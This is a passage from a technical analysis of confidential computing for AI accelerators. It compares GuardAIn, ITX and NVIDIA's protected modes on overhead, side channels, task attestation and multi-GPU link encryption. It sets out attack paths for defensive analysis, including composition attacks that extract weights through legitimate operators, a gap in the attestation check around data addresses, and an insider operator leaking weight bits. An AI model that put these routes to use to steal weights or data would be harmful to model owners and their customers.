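Llama 3 8B took 26 seconds to load, partly because PyTorch had to convert its weights from a number format that the NPU does not support. An untrusted host could not convert encrypted weights, so in real use the AI company would have to convert them before encrypting them.

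Once the model is loaded, each request needs only a little encryption. The effect on GPT-Neo-125M depended heavily on the length of the input:

| Input length in tokens | Added time per request |
|---|---|
| 50 | 16.03% |
| 100 | 13.74% |
| 500 | 5.34% |
| 1,000 | 2.60% |
| 1,500 | 1.55% |
| 2,000 | 0.91% |

Encryption takes a smaller share of the time for longer inputs, because its work grows in proportion to the input while the model's work grows faster. The share also falls with larger models, which take longer to process the same input. With the Llama models, which had 7 to 13 billion weights, the added time stayed below 0.1% at every length tested. For a 256-token input, it was about 0.07% on the base version of Llama 3 8B and 0.004% on the base version of Llama 2 7B. In training, GuardAIn added 0.16% for a language model with 162 million weights and far less for ResNet-152.

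These tests processed one request at a time. Dhar and colleagues say that larger batches raise the overhead slightly. The answers matched those from the unprotected chip.

The low figures depend on spare processor cores. The NPU's Arm cores can decrypt the next request while its main cores work on the current one. Earlier research designs that encrypted data on the GPU lost 15% to 30% of their speed, according to Vaswani and colleagues, although those results came from simulations and old benchmarks.

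### Decrypting a 14-gigabyte model

A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes. Dividing this by each design's speed gives the time to decrypt it:

| Design | Speed | Time to decrypt | Time to lock the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITX | 32 GB/s | 0.44 seconds | Part of the half-minute set-up |
| GuardAIn, 1-kilobyte pieces and 1-gigabyte pages | 6.1 GB/s | 2.3 seconds | 0.0002 seconds |
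| GuardAIn, larger pieces and 4-kilobyte pages | 1.6 GB/s | 8.8 seconds | About 7 seconds |

ITX's engines save more time than the difference between 0.44 and 2.3 seconds. They decrypt the weights as the data arrives, and the weights would take 0.44 seconds to cross the bus even unencrypted. Encryption adds only an IV and tag to each frame, which take up 32 of its 1,024 bytes and lengthen the transfer by about 3%, or 0.01 seconds. GuardAIn can't start decrypting until the encrypted weights are in memory and the host has lost access to that memory. It then reads and rewrites all 14 gigabytes, which adds 2.3 seconds to the copying time.

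The figure for ITX is hypothetical, however, because the IPU's 900 megabytes of memory cannot hold the model. The weights alone would fill 16 IPUs, and the prototype does not encrypt the links between them. If a single IPU fetched the weights again for every token, the bus would limit it to about two tokens per second for one user. The prototype would also start later than GuardAIn because its set-up is slow, even though its engines are faster.

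With better firmware, the remaining difference would be that ITX needs extra silicon while GuardAIn takes longer to start. ITX's additions take up less than 1% of the chip, but the manufacturer has to include them in the design years before anyone uses them, and they add to the cost of every chip, including those sold to customers who never turn them on. GuardAIn needed about 2,000 lines of new code and no new hardware, so Huawei could install it on chips that are already in data centres and correct it later if someone found a flaw.

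In return, the customer waits for decryption each time the model loads. If a service loads a model once a day, even the slowest case of 16 seconds is only 0.02% of the day. But when a service starts extra copies to meet rising demand, the first users of each copy notice the delay. The delay also grows with the model's size. At the same speeds, a 140-gigabyte model would take 23 to 88 seconds to decrypt, on a chip with enough memory to hold it.

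NVIDIA's confidential computing mode falls between the two designs. Making a protected copy of 14 gigabytes would take about 1.3 seconds at the mode's usual speed. Asad and Grunseid found that using more threads in a program does not speed up the CPU's encryption.

Software encryption suits a model that the chip decrypts once and keeps, but it is much less suitable for the constant traffic between accelerators that share a model. Dhar and colleagues say GuardAIn would need dedicated hardware for that traffic.

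### What the host can still see

Encryption hides what a message contains but not how long it is. GuardAIn's browser software divides the notes into tokens and then encrypts them, so the host can estimate how many tokens the hospital sent. It also sees the size of the answer.

If the service sends its answer a few words at a time, the host can record the size and timing of each piece. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes how to infer the topic of a prompt from only the size and timing of the encrypted packets between a user and a language model. The method also worked on services that send several tokens together. The host relays the same packets, so it could try the same attack on the hospital's prompts. To prevent this, the service would have to pad messages to standard lengths and send them at regular intervals, which uses extra bandwidth and delays answers.

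ITX reveals less about timing inside the chip because its compiler fixes the schedule in advance and reading from a tile's memory always takes the same time. The host can count the batches, see their size and measure how long each one takes, but it cannot time individual layers of the model. This protection depends on the compiler producing a program whose memory use does not vary with the data. The model owner can check this before encrypting the program. Dhar and colleagues exclude side channels from GuardAIn's threat model.

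Memory addresses can also leak information. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, describes two kinds of attack on neural networks running on GPUs. In one, the attacker reconstructs the model, including its exact weights, from unencrypted PCIe traffic. Encrypting the traffic prevents this. In the other, the attacker deduces the network's design from memory addresses alone, so encrypting the data does not help. ITX and GuardAIn keep most memory accesses inside the chip's package, where someone watching the PCIe bus cannot see them, but transfers in and out remain visible.

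Such an attack is unnecessary against GuardAIn, because the host already has the list of layers. Even if the AI company disguises the layers' names, the host still has access to the size of each encrypted operator and the amount of memory set aside for its data. An attacker with a copy of Huawei's standard operators could probably identify many of them by size alone.

ITX hides the model's structure better than GuardAIn does, because the model owner compiles the whole model into one encrypted program. The host receives a manifest that lists when the job will exchange data, how much, and under which keys, but not the computations between those exchanges. This makes little difference if the model's design is already public, but a company with an unpublished design would reveal much of it to the cloud provider by using GuardAIn, even if the weights stayed secret.

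## Checking the host's commands and reassigning its other work

With its memory locked, the accelerator still runs the list of tasks that the host wrote before the lock. If those tasks move some of the weights into the output region, the accelerator will encrypt those weights and release them as if they were a summary. A data owner working with the cloud provider could then decrypt them.

The host doesn't need its own operator to extract weights. A language model starts by looking up each token in a large table of weights and copying out a row, so the lookup operator copies weights in normal use. The host could queue the lookup, then the operator that copies results out, and skip everything in between. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack, in which someone combines individually authorised operations to extract data. They say current implementations have no mechanism to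 prevent it.

The accelerator has to check the whole sequence of instructions. Requiring a signature on every operator would not help, since both operators are genuine. Taking the CPU out of the TCB and encrypting everything that enters and leaves the chip is not enough either. GuardNN, a research accelerator, does both, but Vaswani and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the CPU can still tamper with the instruction schedule. Of the 14 designs that Dhar and colleagues compare, only GuardAIn checks the whole sequence, which they call task attestation.

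### GuardAIn's check on the task list

Dhar and colleagues explain the check using three tasks that together multiply two matrices. Operator B₁ copies the matrices in, B₂ multiplies them and B₃ copies the result out. The AI company might supply the operators and the hospital might supply the matrices.

The company shares a key, K_M, with the chip. It uses this key to compute a MAC for each operator, then another MAC over those three in order:

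t₁ = MAC(K_M, B₁), and likewise t₂ and t₃

S = MAC(K_M, t₁ ‖ t₂ ‖ t₃)

A different order would give a different S. The company sends the encrypted operators to the host and S to the hospital. The hospital cannot check S because it does not have K_M, so S has to arrive by a route the host cannot alter.

The host loads the operators at addresses 10, 20 and 30, writes the three tasks and reports the addresses to the hospital. The hospital's software then computes two MACs with K_D, the key that the hospital shares with the chip:

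P₁ = MAC(K_D, 10 ‖ 20 ‖ 30)

P₂ = MAC(K_D, S)

P₁ covers the operators' locations, and P₂ covers the sequence that the hospital has agreed to run. The host passes both to the chip and calls executeModel. The chip locks the host out of its memory and the task queue, so the list can no longer change, and makes three checks:

1. The scheduler reads the starting address in each queued task, computes a MAC over the addresses with K_D and compares it with P₁.
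2. The chip's encryption program decrypts the operator at each address and checks its MAC.
3. The same program recomputes S from the operators it found, computes the MAC of S with K_D and compares the result with P₂.

The chip stops if any check fails, and it decrypts the weights only after all three succeed. A hostile host that alters the list can either report the original addresses to the hospital or report the altered ones so that P₁ matches.

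| Attack | Addresses in the queue | Host reports 10, 20, 30 | Host reports the altered addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a copy task, using a duplicate of B₃ at address 40 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | Check 1 fails | Check 3 fails because the approved sequence has only three operators |
| Swap the multiplication and the copy out | 10, 30, 20 | Check 1 fails | Check 3 fails because the order is different |
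| Redirect the multiplication to the host's own program at address 50 | 10, 50, 30 | Check 1 fails | Check 2 fails because the program has no valid MAC |

If the host puts another genuine operator at address 50, check 2 succeeds but check 3 fails. A dishonest data owner cannot help the host pass these checks because, although the data owner can approve any addresses, it cannot compute S for a different sequence without K_M.

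The check also lets the AI company enforce its own rules. To make it harder to reconstruct the model from its answers, Dhar and colleagues suggest adding operators that refuse requests after a certain number of queries or add noise to the input. If the host removes these operators from the list, the check fails.

However, the check as Dhar and colleagues describe it covers only part of each task. None of the MACs include the locations of the task's data and working space, which the task also contains. Suppose the host leaves all three operators in order but changes the source of the final copy from the matrix product to the weights. All three checks would still succeed. GuardAIn's rule against overlapping regions would not catch this either, because the output region is new and only the source is wrong. The host cannot edit tasks after the lock, but it could make this change beforehand. The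 firmware may have another safeguard, but the paper does not describe one.

To close this gap, the AI company could sign a description of how the tasks connect, for example that the third task must read what the second one wrote. The chip would then compare the host's list with that description. The company cannot sign the data addresses themselves in advance, because the host chooses them when it loads the model.

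### Compiling the whole program in advance

ITX avoids the problem because it doesn't take a task list from the host. Before the model owner encrypts the program, Graphcore's compiler divides each layer of the model among the IPU's tiles, assigns the memory and schedules every calculation and transfer. Vaswani and colleagues write that the compiled program defines the job's "entire data and control flow", including its transfers to and from the host.

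The three attacks on GuardAIn therefore have no direct equivalent in ITX. The host has no queue in which to add or reorder tasks, and it cannot redirect a starting address because the addresses are inside the encrypted program. The encrypted program also contains the locations of the data, so ITX does not share the gap in GuardAIn's check. The host could still try to supply a different program, but ITX is designed to detect this by comparing the program's hash with the job's manifest.

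In exchange, the participants have to trust the compiler, and the model owner has to settle everything before the job starts. Changing the model or the amount of data it processes at once requires a new program and a new manifest. The participants must then review the new manifest and agree on new keys with the chip.

GuardAIn is more flexible because the host can still decide where to load each operator, and developers can keep using PyTorch. But its sequence check also requires a complete list of operators in advance. Dhar and colleagues explain that PyTorch prepares all the operators before running any of them in graph mode, but sends each one as soon as it is ready in eager mode. Eager mode suits interactive work, but if every list contains only one operator, there is no order to check, and the host can again choose what runs next.

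Training needs a fixed list as well. Each round runs the model forward, works backwards to find how each weight affected the error, and updates the weights. In GuardAIn, the model owner compiles these three stages into a single graph beforehand.

### Fused operators

To stop composition attacks, Thiergart and colleagues also suggest allowing only fused operators verified not to leak data, either alone or in combination. A fused operator performs several steps as one program, so the host cannot intervene between them. If the lookup, the model's layers and the final calculation were all in one operator, the host could not run the lookup alone and copy out the result.

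Fusing operators also makes verification easier. A host could write a million different three-task lists with 100 approved operators, but only 27 with three fused operators. Verification would also have to cover every memory location the host might supply, unless the operator or the chip restricts those locations.

With this approach, the AI company can write the fused operators itself and does not have to persuade a chip maker to add a sequence check. But it takes considerable work, because a team that changes one step has to rebuild and re-verify the whole fused operator, and a large fused operator is harder to write and reuse than several small ones. The draft standard does not specify a verification method. It gives fused operators and sequence checks as examples of how to meet its requirement, and leaves open whether either is feasible for the work AI companies expect to do.

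### Approved operators that leak

Neither a sequence check nor ITX's compiled program protects against bugs in an approved operator. Suppose a bug makes the multiplication operator read past the end of its input when the matrices have an unusual shape. A data owner could choose that shape and receive some of the neighbouring weights in the output. Every MAC would still be correct, because the chip is running the code that the AI company approved. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that such a bug could leak parts of the model, but leave it out of scope.

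A malicious operator is harder to find than a faulty one. A dishonest employee of the AI company could write an operator that hides a few bits of the weights in the least significant digits of each answer. The answers would look normal, and an accomplice posing as a customer could collect the bits over many requests. Encrypting the output for the data owner would not prevent this, because the accomplice is the data owner.

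Only the fused-operator approach requires someone to examine what the code does. The accelerator itself checks only a signature, so the protection depends on how good that examination is. With ITX, participants can compile the source code themselves to confirm that the program matches it, but they still depend on a reviewer to notice any flaws in the source.

### Where the host's other jobs can go

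An ordinary host does much more than write the task list. Some of its other jobs involve unencrypted data or decisions that affect security, so a design that doesn't trust the host has to move those jobs elsewhere.

| Job | What it involves | Where it can move |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenising | Splitting text into tokens | The customer's browser |
| Sampling | Choosing the next token from the model's scores | The browser, or an approved operator on the accelerator |
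| Batching | Grouping several customers' requests | A small trusted server, or the accelerator's firmware |
| Memory tables | Recording where each item is in memory | The compiler, or the accelerator's firmware |
| Checkpoints | Saving unfinished work | The accelerator encrypts them and the host stores them |
| Debugging | Inspecting memory and timing operators | A separate machine without protected data |

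Tokenising is the easiest to move. GuardAIn already leaves it to the hospital's browser, which only needs a copy of the model's vocabulary.

Sampling is harder to reassign. For each new token, a language model produces a score for every entry in its vocabulary, and the sampling software uses the scores to pick one entry. GuardAIn encrypts all the scores and returns them to the data owner. If the browser has to choose each token and send it back, a 500-token summary needs 500 round trips, or 25 seconds of waiting at 50 milliseconds each. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per score, the browser would also download 128 megabytes. The full scores reveal more about the model than the chosen tokens do, which helps a customer trying to copy it.

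The accelerator could run the sampling as an operator instead and return only the finished text. It would then have to generate its own random numbers, because a host that supplied them could influence which words the model produced.

Vaswani and colleagues describe two arrangements for batching. If a model has a few regular customers, ITX can give each one its own key in the encryption engines. For a large and changing group, they propose a front-end server inside a CPU TEE, which would receive the customers' requests, group them and re-encrypt them under a few keys. This puts a CPU back into the TCB, but the front end is small, does not depend on the model and can run on a different machine from the accelerator. An attacker who broke into it could read the patients' notes but would not get the weights.

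The compiler can take over the memory tables, as in ITX, if the job's memory use is predictable. GuardAIn leaves them on the host and has the chip check the most dangerous requests. Checkpoints can stay on the host if they are encrypted. ITX derives the key for its checkpoints from secret numbers supplied by all the participants, so a job can resume only if every participant supplies their number again.

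Debugging is affected the most, because GuardAIn's control processor intercepts every command from the host and blocks those that inspect memory or measure operators, which could also be used to extract the weights. The cloud provider's engineers therefore can't use these commands to find out why a protected model slows down or gives strange answers. The AI company can try to reproduce the fault on its own machines with the real weights, but it doesn't have the patient's notes. Some faults appear only with particular inputs, so the company may need the hospital's cooperation to find them.

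Moving work off the host can also make a service faster. *Blink* (2026) describes a system that runs language models without involving the CPU in each token. According to the paper, the host in every mainstream system has to update the batch, manage memory and launch more work after each step. The paper cites profiling studies which found that this scheduling can take up to half of the response time on fast accelerators. *Blink* moves these jobs to the GPU and to a network card with its own processor. The system is designed for speed, and a secure version would have to add the network card to the TCB if the card handled plaintext or made decisions that the GPU did not check. But the potential speedup gives chip makers a commercial reason to support an accelerator that manages its own work.

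### Why GuardAIn serves one customer at a time

GuardAIn's limit of one customer per chip guards against a dishonest AI company, whose operators could otherwise copy one customer's notes into another's output. The sequence check would not stop this because the company approves the operators.

Dhar and colleagues outline a possible solution in which the chip labels each page of memory with its owner and tracks how data moves between pages as the operators run, so that nothing derived from one customer's notes can reach another's output. The labels are only reliable if the host cannot change them, but on the Ascend NPU, the accelerator's memory is part of the host's address space, and software on the host manages the table of pages. Huawei would first have to move that job to the NPU, which would require major changes to its software.

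The researchers first dismissed sharing as irrelevant, but in the later version of their paper they list its absence as a limitation and note that it would be useful for running several small models on one chip.

Sharing also matters for very large models. *BOOST* (2026) reports that the language model DeepSeek R1 has 670 gigabytes of weights. Each user with a context of about 32,000 tokens adds only 1 gigabyte for the KV cache, the intermediate results that the model keeps to avoid reprocessing earlier tokens. Serving 100 such users therefore takes about 770 gigabytes with one shared copy of the weights, but 67,100 gigabytes, or 87 times as much, with a separate copy for each user. The weights are too large for one of today's accelerators, but the same reasoning applies to a group of accelerators that serves one customer at a time.

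The provider would lose speed as well as memory. To generate a token, the accelerator has to read weights from its memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. When it processes several customers' requests together, it can read each weight once and use it for all of them. A provider could instead let customers take turns on one chip, clearing their data in between, but the chip would then have to read the weights separately for each customer.

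### Work that does not follow a fixed list

Most commercial services now use continuous batching. *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate* (2026) explains that the software updates the batch at every step, admitting a new request as soon as another finishes. The operators may stay the same between steps, but the number of users and the locations of their data change. An AI company could approve a separate task list for each of several batch sizes, which would fix the order of the operators but not the data they use.

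The locations are the bigger problem. vLLM, for example, divides the KV cache into blocks and keeps a table of which blocks belong to which request. If the host controls the table, it can point one customer's request at another customer's blocks without changing any operator. The model would then answer the first customer using the second customer's cached data. A secure version needs the accelerator to manage the table, or at least to check who owns each block before using it.

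Mixture-of-experts models are also a poor fit for fixed lists. They contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router inside the model selects a few of them for each token, so the operators or weights that the accelerator needs next depend on the data. If a layer selects 8 of 256 experts, there are about 400 trillion possible selections, too many to approve separately. If the host launched the chosen experts as individual tasks, it would also see which ones the model had selected, which would reveal something about the notes.

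One solution is an operator that contains the whole layer and follows the router's choice inside the chip, so the task list stays the same for every token. The AI company must make sure that this larger operator cannot fetch the wrong data. Its running time may also still vary with the choice of experts. Running every expert each time would remove that variation but undo most of the design's savings in computation.

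Interpretability research is even harder to support. Researchers study how a model works by recording its internal values, changing some of them and running it again. They often decide what to measure next after seeing the last result, so they cannot list every operator at the start. An operator that can output any value inside the model could also output its weights, and a sequence check cannot distinguish a legitimate experiment from an attempt to steal them.

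Thiergart and colleagues place this research inside the isolated part of the network where systems have direct access to the weights, and they require all code that runs there to be tested and signed. A company could reduce the resulting delay by approving a standard set of measurements in advance and letting researchers choose among them. An experiment that needed a new kind of measurement would still have to wait for approval.

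## Protecting work spread over many accelerators

So far the hospital's request has run on one accelerator, but many large models do not fit on one. Dhar and colleagues report that Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, takes up 147 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. That requires at least five of their 32-gigabyte NPUs or two of NVIDIA's 94-gigabyte H100s. Training usually takes many more chips, for speed as well as memory. The chips exchange data over an interconnect, a set of direct links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. An attacker who can read these links may be able to get the data without breaking into any chip.

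### What crosses the links

In data parallelism, every chip holds a full copy of the model and works on different inputs. During inference, the chips exchange nothing. During training, each chip calculates gradients, which show how to adjust each weight, and the chips average them before updating their copies. An eavesdropper with an old copy of the model could use the gradients to update it, and gradients can also reveal training examples. In a common variant, each chip stores only a slice of the weights and fetches the rest from the other chips as needed, so the weights also cross the links.

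Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips. The chip with layers 1 to 40 sends its activations, the intermediate values for each token, to the chip with layers 41 to 80. These activations are computed from the patient's notes, and someone who had both them and the first 40 layers could probably work out much of the text.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer across chips. Suppose a layer multiplies the inputs 2 and 5 by the weights 3 and 4 and adds the results, giving 26. Chip A holds the first weight and gets 6, while chip B holds the second and gets 20. The chips must exchange these results before the next layer can start. An eavesdropper who sees the 6 and knows that A's input was 2 can calculate that the weight is 3. In a real layer, each result mixes thousands of weights, so recovering them would take many inputs and much harder mathematics. But a dishonest data owner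 can choose the inputs, so intercepted activations put both the weights and the notes at risk.

Mixture-of-experts models can also place their experts on different chips. The links then carry activations to the chip that holds the chosen expert, so the destination alone reveals part of the router's choice.

Tensor parallelism sends far more data between chips than pipeline parallelism. For a 4,000-token prompt, a pipeline running an 80-layer model that represents each token by 8,192 two-byte numbers sends about 66 megabytes from one chip to the next. With tensor parallelism, each chip sends at least that much at every layer, for a total of at least 5.2 gigabytes.

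### What a group of chips needs

If the chips do not trust the host, each has to check the others' attestation reports and agree on keys with them, much as the hospital does with a single chip. A separate key for every pair requires 28 keys for eight chips and 2,556 for 72. One key for the whole group is simpler, but a single compromised chip could then forge messages from any other. Chips sharing a key would also have to avoid using the same IV twice, for example by including the sender's number in it.

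These checks are not enough if the host controls which chips belong to the group. Suppose the host configures the first chip in a pipeline to send its activations to chip C for the remaining layers. C is a genuine accelerator with approved firmware, so it passes attestation. But the attacker has rented C as an ordinary customer and loaded a different program on it. The first chip encrypts the activations for C. C decrypts them, and the attacker's program returns them encrypted with the attacker's key, so the attacker can read them even though both chips followed their instructions correctly.

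To prevent this, the hospital and the AI company could sign a list of the chips in the job and each chip's role. Each chip would use the list's hash to derive its keys, as ITX does with a job's manifest. C would have a different list and therefore a different key. The list has to give positions as well as identities, or the host could skip part of the model by sending one chip's output to the wrong successor. When a chip fails, the owners or a trusted member of the group must approve its replacement, and the group needs new keys so that the old chip cannot rejoin. If the host alone can change the list, the host is back in the TCB, even if the links are strongly encrypted.

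Large groups of accelerators often connect through switches, which forward traffic between chips. A switch that handles only encrypted messages can delay or discard them, as the host can in a single-chip design, but it cannot read them. A switch is part of the TCB if the chips rely on its routing tables to determine which other chips they are communicating with, or if it adds up partial results as they pass through, which requires access to the plaintext.

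### Where GuardAIn stops

GuardAIn protects one NPU at a time. According to Dhar and colleagues, it can already run separately on several NPUs for data-parallel inference. Pipeline parallelism would require one chip to encrypt its output and the next to decrypt it. Tensor parallelism would require every chip to encrypt its partial results before broadcasting them, and the others to decrypt them before adding them up. The prototype does neither, which the researchers list as a limitation.

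The main obstacle is speed. The links between Ascend 910A chips carry 480 gigabits per second, or 60 gigabytes. GuardAIn's software encryption, at about 1.6 gigabytes per second on large pieces of data, is about 37 times too slow. Even at its peak of 6.1 gigabytes per second, it is 10 times too slow. Applied to the 80-layer model, and to the gradients of a smaller model with 7 billion weights, those speeds give the following times:

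| What one chip sends | Amount | Time on the link | Encryption at 6.1 GB/s | Encryption at 1.6 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, 4,000-token prompt | 66 MB | 0.001 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| Tensor parallelism, same prompt | 5.2 GB | 0.09 seconds | 0.9 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| Gradients for one training step | 14 GB | 0.23 seconds | 2.3 seconds | 8.8 seconds |

The receiving chip then has to decrypt the data at a similar speed. On these figures, software encryption might be fast enough for a pipeline, since a large model takes seconds to answer, but it would leave the chips idle under tensor parallelism and in training. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the traffic needs dedicated encryption hardware, and they expect even a pipeline to require significant design changes. For instance, GuardAIn's sequence check covers the task list of one chip, so it would not show whether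 the input came from the right chip.

Newer links widen the gap. NVIDIA lists its sixth-generation NVLink at 3.6 terabytes per second between GPUs, which is 60 times the speed of the Ascend links.

### Eight GPUs in one virtual machine

NVIDIA's first confidential GPUs also lacked encryption between chips. Chrapek and colleagues note that NVLink traffic between H100s is unprotected, so GPUs have to go through the host to communicate securely.

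Protected PCIe, a separate mode for servers with eight Hopper GPUs, avoids that detour. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how one confidential virtual machine receives all eight GPUs and the server's four NVSwitches, the chips that route NVLink traffic. NVIDIA extended attestation to cover the switches. Traffic between the CPU and the GPUs still goes through encrypted bounce buffers, but traffic between GPUs crosses NVLink unencrypted because NVIDIA left out encryption there to improve performance.

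This settles membership by giving one customer the whole group. No other customer's GPU is on the links, so the links don't need encryption to keep customers apart. The drawbacks are that a customer who needs two GPUs has to take eight, and that the CPU's TEE stays in the TCB.

Someone with physical access could still read the links. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms this and calls the mode "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security". The reply adds that equipment to decode NVLink may be hard to obtain because NVLink is proprietary, that an attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, and that the probe might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice. Probing NVLink is indeed difficult, since it has no equivalent of the memory slot into which the TEE.fail researchers inserted their board. But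 TEE.fail showed that probing equipment can become cheap, so its scarcity is weak protection against a state agency.

The Blackwell generation encrypts NVLink in hardware for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine, though the feature came later than the chips. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user found that NVLink did not appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs. Someone replied that support would come in a later release, and the thread ends with confirmation that eight-GPU B200 systems work with driver 590.

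The same thread contains an assurance that encryption will not degrade performance, because the hardware encrypts at or near the full speed of the link. However, Asad and Grunseid found that encryption on four B200s slowed direct copies between GPUs by 11% to 18% and increased the time for small writes from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. They put the loss at about 10% for the operation that adds up partial results across GPUs, but the speeds they report for it, 185 gigabytes per second without encryption and 156 with it, imply a loss of 16%.

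The effect on a whole job depends on how much of its time goes to these exchanges:

| Job | How the GPUs share it | Effect of turning protection on |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | Tensor parallelism across eight | Throughput about 3% lower |
| Same | Tensor parallelism across four | Throughput 1.5% lower |
| MiniMax-M2.7, about 32,000 in and 256 out | Four GPUs, tensor parallelism in pairs | Throughput 14.5% lower |
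| Qwen3.5-397B, about 32,000 in and 256 out | Eight GPUs, no tensor parallelism | Throughput 1.9% lower |
| Training a dense 41-billion-weight model, 16-bit | Tensor parallelism across eight | Each step 13% longer |
| Same, 8-bit | Tensor parallelism across eight | Each step 24% longer |
| Training a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion weights | Experts spread across eight | Each step 11% longer |

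Most of the loss in serving comes from processing the prompt, when the GPUs exchange activations for all its tokens at once. With 1,024-token prompts on eight GPUs, the loss fell from 14.4% for 256-token answers to 1.1% for 2,048-token answers, although single runs varied by about two percentage points. The loss grew with prompt length for MiniMax and shrank for Qwen, as one would expect if tensor parallelism were the cause, although comparing two different models does not isolate its effect. Using fewer GPUs can also reduce the loss. On MiniMax, four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight with about half the loss.

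Confidential mode also blocks multicast, in which an NVSwitch copies one GPU's message to several others. Software that relies on multicast has to send the data another way.

### A switch fabric that the host manages

Encrypted links let several customers share an eight-GPU server. Yin and Wang tested this on a B300 server in 2026 and described their results as the first public measurements of it. The host divides the fabric of GPUs and switches into partitions, which are sets of GPUs allowed to communicate over NVLink.

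Two programs on the host control the fabric. According to NVIDIA's guide to Fabric Manager, the NVLink Subnet Manager writes the switches' routing tables, while Fabric Manager sets up routing on the GPUs and manages the partitions. Both reach the switches through a bridge device on the GPU board.

On Yin and Wang's server, Fabric Manager offered 15 fixed partitions: one with eight GPUs, two with four, four with two and eight with one. Activating or removing a partition took 10 to 20 seconds. Inside a confidential virtual machine with two GPUs, data moved between them at 510 gigabytes per second, about 45 times as fast as a single process could copy data from the CPU to a GPU. With NVLink turned off, the software fell back to ordinary network connections at about 10 megabytes per second.

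Two customers with two GPUs each could run at the same time, and each saw only its own GPUs. Two virtual machines with four GPUs each also started together and passed attestation, but software problems prevented Yin and Wang from running computations on them. A fault in Fabric Manager blocked tests with all eight GPUs in one partition. The researchers did not test operations that combine results across a group of GPUs, or compare NVLink speeds with and without encryption.

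These tests show that customers stay separate when the host sets up the partitions correctly, but a customer can't confirm that the host has done so. The virtual machine can check its own TDX evidence, the reports from its GPUs, and the health and layout of the links it can see, but not which version of Fabric Manager set up the partition, how the host configured it, or where the switches' routing tables send the traffic. Yin and Wang describe the control software, which a customer with one GPU doesn't depend on, as "host-trusted".

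It is unclear how much a hostile host could gain from this. The host could certainly cut the links and could probably measure the traffic. Encryption should keep misdirected data unreadable as long as only genuine members of the group have the keys. Yin and Wang do not report how the GPUs agree on those keys or whether Fabric Manager can influence the choice of members. They do not demonstrate an attack, but they did see errors inside virtual machines when the fabric's partition information accidentally went out of date.

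The researchers suggest moving Fabric Manager into a virtual machine that can attest itself, and signing the routing information. This would let customers check the control software, but it would add another program and another use of the CPU's TEE to the TCB. The GPUs could instead enforce a customer-signed list of members, and the host could then manage the switches without being trusted.

### Links between servers

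NVIDIA supports confidential computing on up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs with encrypted NVLink, so larger jobs have to span multiple servers. Network cards normally speed up transfers between servers by reading and writing GPU memory directly, a technique called GPUDirect RDMA. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode blocks it. The data has to travel from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other CPU and then to the other GPU, passing through the slow bounce buffers at both ends.

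This affects services that process prompts on one group of GPUs and generate answers on another, because they must move each user's KV cache from the first group to the second. At about 10 gigabytes per second, a 1-gigabyte cache would take roughly a tenth of a second to leave the first GPU and another tenth to enter the second. Asad and Grunseid did not measure such a service, and Yin and Wang left the study of links between servers for later work. TDISP could restore the direct path by admitting both the GPU and the network card to the confidential virtual machine, but the software was not ready on the system Asad and Grunseid tested.

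With TDISP, the network card becomes another trusted device. The card could stay outside the TCB if the accelerator first encrypted its data with a key shared only with the receiving accelerator. The accelerator would need encryption hardware fast enough for the network, and would have to limit the card to reading encrypted regions of its memory. Storage could work the same way, since a drive can hold encrypted weights and checkpoints without a key. The accelerator would still need a way to detect an old checkpoint, a problem ITX leaves unsolved.

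NVIDIA's newer systems encrypt links across a whole rack. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* says the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts data across its high-speed interconnects, with network encryption at up to 800 gigabits per second. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises "near-unencrypted performance" at that scale. This extends confidential computing from 8 GPUs to 72, but it still requires trusting the host's processor. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, NVIDIA says the Vera CPU's confidential computing feature makes the rack-wide TEE possible.

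In a data centre, the provider's management software decides which machines and devices each job receives. Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues explain in *Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale* that protecting each machine separately is not enough, because a malicious provider could assign two customers to the same region of memory, turn off a device's protection during a job, or cable devices together in a way that bypasses the security hardware. Their design attests each machine's initial configuration, locks it, and checks the provider's later decisions against rules that keep customers apart. A separate hardware controller does this for drives and older accelerators that have no TEE.

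Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues report an average overhead of 1.5% to 5%, and estimate that the controller could support up to 2,236 NPUs or 117 solid-state drives. The NPU figure is for an image-recognition network, which exchanges far less data between chips than a large language model under tensor parallelism. Their system relies on CPU TEEs to run the customer's software. It shows that independent hardware can check the provider's allocation decisions, but it does not show that a large model can run across many servers with every host untrusted.

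## Weaknesses that remain inside the accelerator

With the host out of the TCB, the security of the hospital's notes depends on the accelerator alone. But an accelerator is itself a computer, with several processors, its own firmware and sometimes its own operating system.

### What the hospital still trusts in an Ascend 910A

GuardAIn depends on at least eight parts of the NPU:

| Part | Its job under GuardAIn | What a failure could allow |
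|---|---|---|
| Hardware security module | Holds the root key and both owners' keys | Another machine could impersonate the chip |
| Control processor, running a small Linux kernel | Starts the chip and filters the host's commands | The host could use debugging commands to inspect memory |
| Memory manager, a driver on the control processor | Removes and restores the host's access | The host could read the plain text |
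| SMMU | Blocks every address without an entry | The host could read the plain text |
| Task scheduler, part circuit and part firmware | Puts locking, checking and decryption in order | The chip could decrypt before it locks |
| Encryption program, on four Arm cores | Decrypts the data and checks the operators | The chip could run a forged operator |
| 32 AI cores | Run the AI company's operators | An operator could reach memory outside its own region |
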